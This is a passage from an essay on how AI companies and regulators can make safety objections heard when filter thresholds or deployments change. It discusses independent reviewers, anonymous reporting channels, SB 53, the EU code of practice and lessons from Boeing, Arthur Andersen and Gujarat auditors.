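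Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers have safety staff who work outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, and who have the power to stop a deployment. They also recommend that companies document every safety objection, answer it in writing and escalate it by a separate route. Other people can then check the reasons given in the answer. When OpenAI's testers said that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off, a rule like this would have made somebody write down why that didn't matter, which might have been hard to do without asking what worried the testers.

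Reviewers who are independent on an organization chart can have little independence in practice. Boeing employees carried out much of the 737 MAX's safety analysis on behalf of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. Arthur Andersen had a Professional Standards Group to hold auditors to the firm's highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice about Enron. Moore and colleagues want legal protection for such groups.

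Staff whose objections change nothing also need another place to raise them. Barkett and colleagues suggest a channel modeled on the one American aviation uses, where people report incidents anonymously and nobody looks for someone to blame. Such a channel could help people like the software engineers in Widder's study, many of whom feared for their jobs. People who haven't noticed a problem won't report one, but the channel could send them other people's reports.

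### What companies and the law require

Under their published safety policies, the largest AI developers keep the final decision inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the Safety Advisory Group only to make recommendations, although since 2024 a board committee has had the power to delay a launch. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and allowed staff to report breaches anonymously. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relied on internal councils that year. Companies revise these documents often. All three were written for severe dangers from powerful models, so they don't clearly apply to a product manager who repeatedly adjusts a fraud filter.

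The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but all three companies signed it. It calls for an executive who doesn't also run research or product development to be in charge of monitoring the most serious risks. This role is the closest thing in AI to NASA's technical authority. The code also encourages companies to give staff enough independence to assess risks without bias, and to remind them every year how to report concerns. For many models it calls for independent outside evaluators, but the developer still picks them, as Gujarat's factories picked their auditors. Barkett and colleagues would go further and use evaluators who are paid by someone other than the developer and can publish their findings.

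California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change to it within 30 days. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. The law's rules on reporting are stronger. Companies must give certain employees an anonymous channel for serious concerns and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing in response, which comes close to a right to an answer. They must also share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter.

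However, those employees are the ones who work on critical safety incidents, and the law covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The European code also focuses on large-scale dangers. Neither offers much to an analyst who thinks her company has loosened its fraud filter too far. This narrow focus has some merit, since a law that required outside approval for every cut-off would leave filters stuck at bad settings for months. But companies will have to design their own reviews of ordinary threshold changes.

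### Training, codes and fines

Ethics codes are much cheaper than independent reviewers, but accountants already had plenty of them. A rule against conflicts of interest has little effect on people who are sure their professionalism protects them, as Joseph Berardino of Arthur Andersen was. General teaching about bias has the same weakness, because people tend to apply it to everyone but themselves. A general moral reminder did no better when 25 laboratories tested it.

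A more specific lesson did work in a study by Lu and colleagues. They had nearly 700 Americans type out tongue twisters, then told them they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then divided a £1 penalty between the two. Both the other participant and the decider were fictional. Some participants had a fair decider, who took 75p from them, and others had an unfair one, who took only 25p. The researchers expected people to think better of the decider who had cheated in their favor. Half the participants had first read a short explanation of this bias, with instructions to judge people by fairness instead, and the bias disappeared among them.

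This is more than most ethics training has been shown to achieve, but the lesson described the exact mistake shortly before participants had a chance to make it. They also had to answer questions confirming that they had understood the lesson, so some may have just given the answer the researchers recommended. An annual integrity course doesn't give people such a specific warning right before they make a decision. A filter team could come closer by having graders spend a minute before each labeling session reading a warning that people who want a launch tend to see borderline requests as harmless. The warning might well stop working once graders had read it fifty times.

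Fines can lead people to treat a moral question as a financial one, as a small fine seemed to do with the factory managers in Tenbrunsel and Messick's experiment. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and its strictest rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these, one violation would cost at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which an executive could easily regard as a fee. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

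Larger penalties don't help if nobody checks the work. Regulators in Gujarat could already strike off dishonest auditors and close factories, but auditors lied anyway until somebody started repeating their measurements. Inside a company, docking a team's bonus for every missed harm could backfire by giving the team a reason to stop looking for missed harms or stop classifying them as harms. The auditors' bonus in Gujarat avoided this problem because it rewarded accuracy rather than clean results. Likewise, an engineer who correctly forecasts 22 extra missed harms a day should get full credit for the forecast, but should have to justify allowing those harms separately.

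### Failing to see, or failing to win

Some of these designs make people more likely to notice a harm, and others give power to people who have already noticed it. A company that picks the wrong kind could spend a lot of money without fixing the problem.

| Design | If staff don't see the harm | If staff see it but lack power |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a decision beforehand to someone whose views they don't know | Should help, by making them look for objections | Helps only if that person can stop the change |
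| A short, specific lesson before labeling | May help | No help |
| Repeat checks by outsiders | Help, by finding harms that staff missed | Help if someone has to act on the results |
| Reviewers whom the product team doesn't choose or pay | Help if the reviewer sees the harm | Help, because the reviewer can safely agree with them |
| A separate safety authority with a veto | Helps if the authority sees the harm | Helps if the authority agrees with them |
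| Written answers to objections | No help, since nobody objects | Help |
| Protected reporting | Little direct help | Helps |

Written answers and protected reporting appeal to companies because they cost little and show respect for staff. But if the problem is ethical fading, staff won't see anything to report, and executives may take the lack of reports as good news. The opposite mistake is to teach an engineer to notice harm when they have already objected three times and been overruled.

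A company could find out which problem it has by asking staff, before a change goes to review, what they considered and what they would choose if the decision were theirs. If staff rarely mention missed harms, they need help noticing them. If they mention these harms and would have chosen a stricter setting than the one that launched, they need more power or a better hearing. They might also be wrong, which is why a hearing may be better than a veto. Most large companies would probably find both problems.

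### What independent reviewers get wrong

A reviewer from outside the team usually knows less about the filter than the team does. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced AI systems mainly by building them, so the knowledge gap between developers and outsiders grows every year. An outsider may insist on an old threshold after a better classifier has made it pointless. Colleagues from another product would know more, but they may be lenient with a team that will review their own changes next month.

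Tetlock and Mellers explain why accountability can't make up for missing knowledge. They imagine three analysts who are equally good at telling which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons, but who differ in how many false alarms they will accept to avoid a miss. Unless accountability gives the analysts better information or methods, it can only change the mix of errors. The same is true of adding a reviewer who has only the filter team's test results.

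The reviewer's bias will depend on whom the reviewer hears from. If a company held its safety reviewer accountable only for missed harms, the reviewer in the earlier example of a million requests a day would choose setting A over setting B whatever the filter guarded against, and would then ask for something even stricter. People whose requests the filter refused would complain to the product team, so the reviewer would know as little about them as the product team knows about missed harms. To prevent this, the company should have outsiders recheck samples of both blocked and answered requests, and judge the reviewer on both.

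Independent review may also lead threshold staff to feel that the ethics is now someone else's job. An engineer who used to worry about a change may start sending it to the reviewer without worrying, much as Uber's designers counted on the operator to look up. The reviewer, seeing a tidy proposal from an expert, may assume that the engineer has thought it through. The company can make this less likely by having the engineer write down her recommendation and the harm she expects from it before she learns who will review it. Otherwise, the only person thinking about the harm may be a reviewer who doesn't understand the filter.
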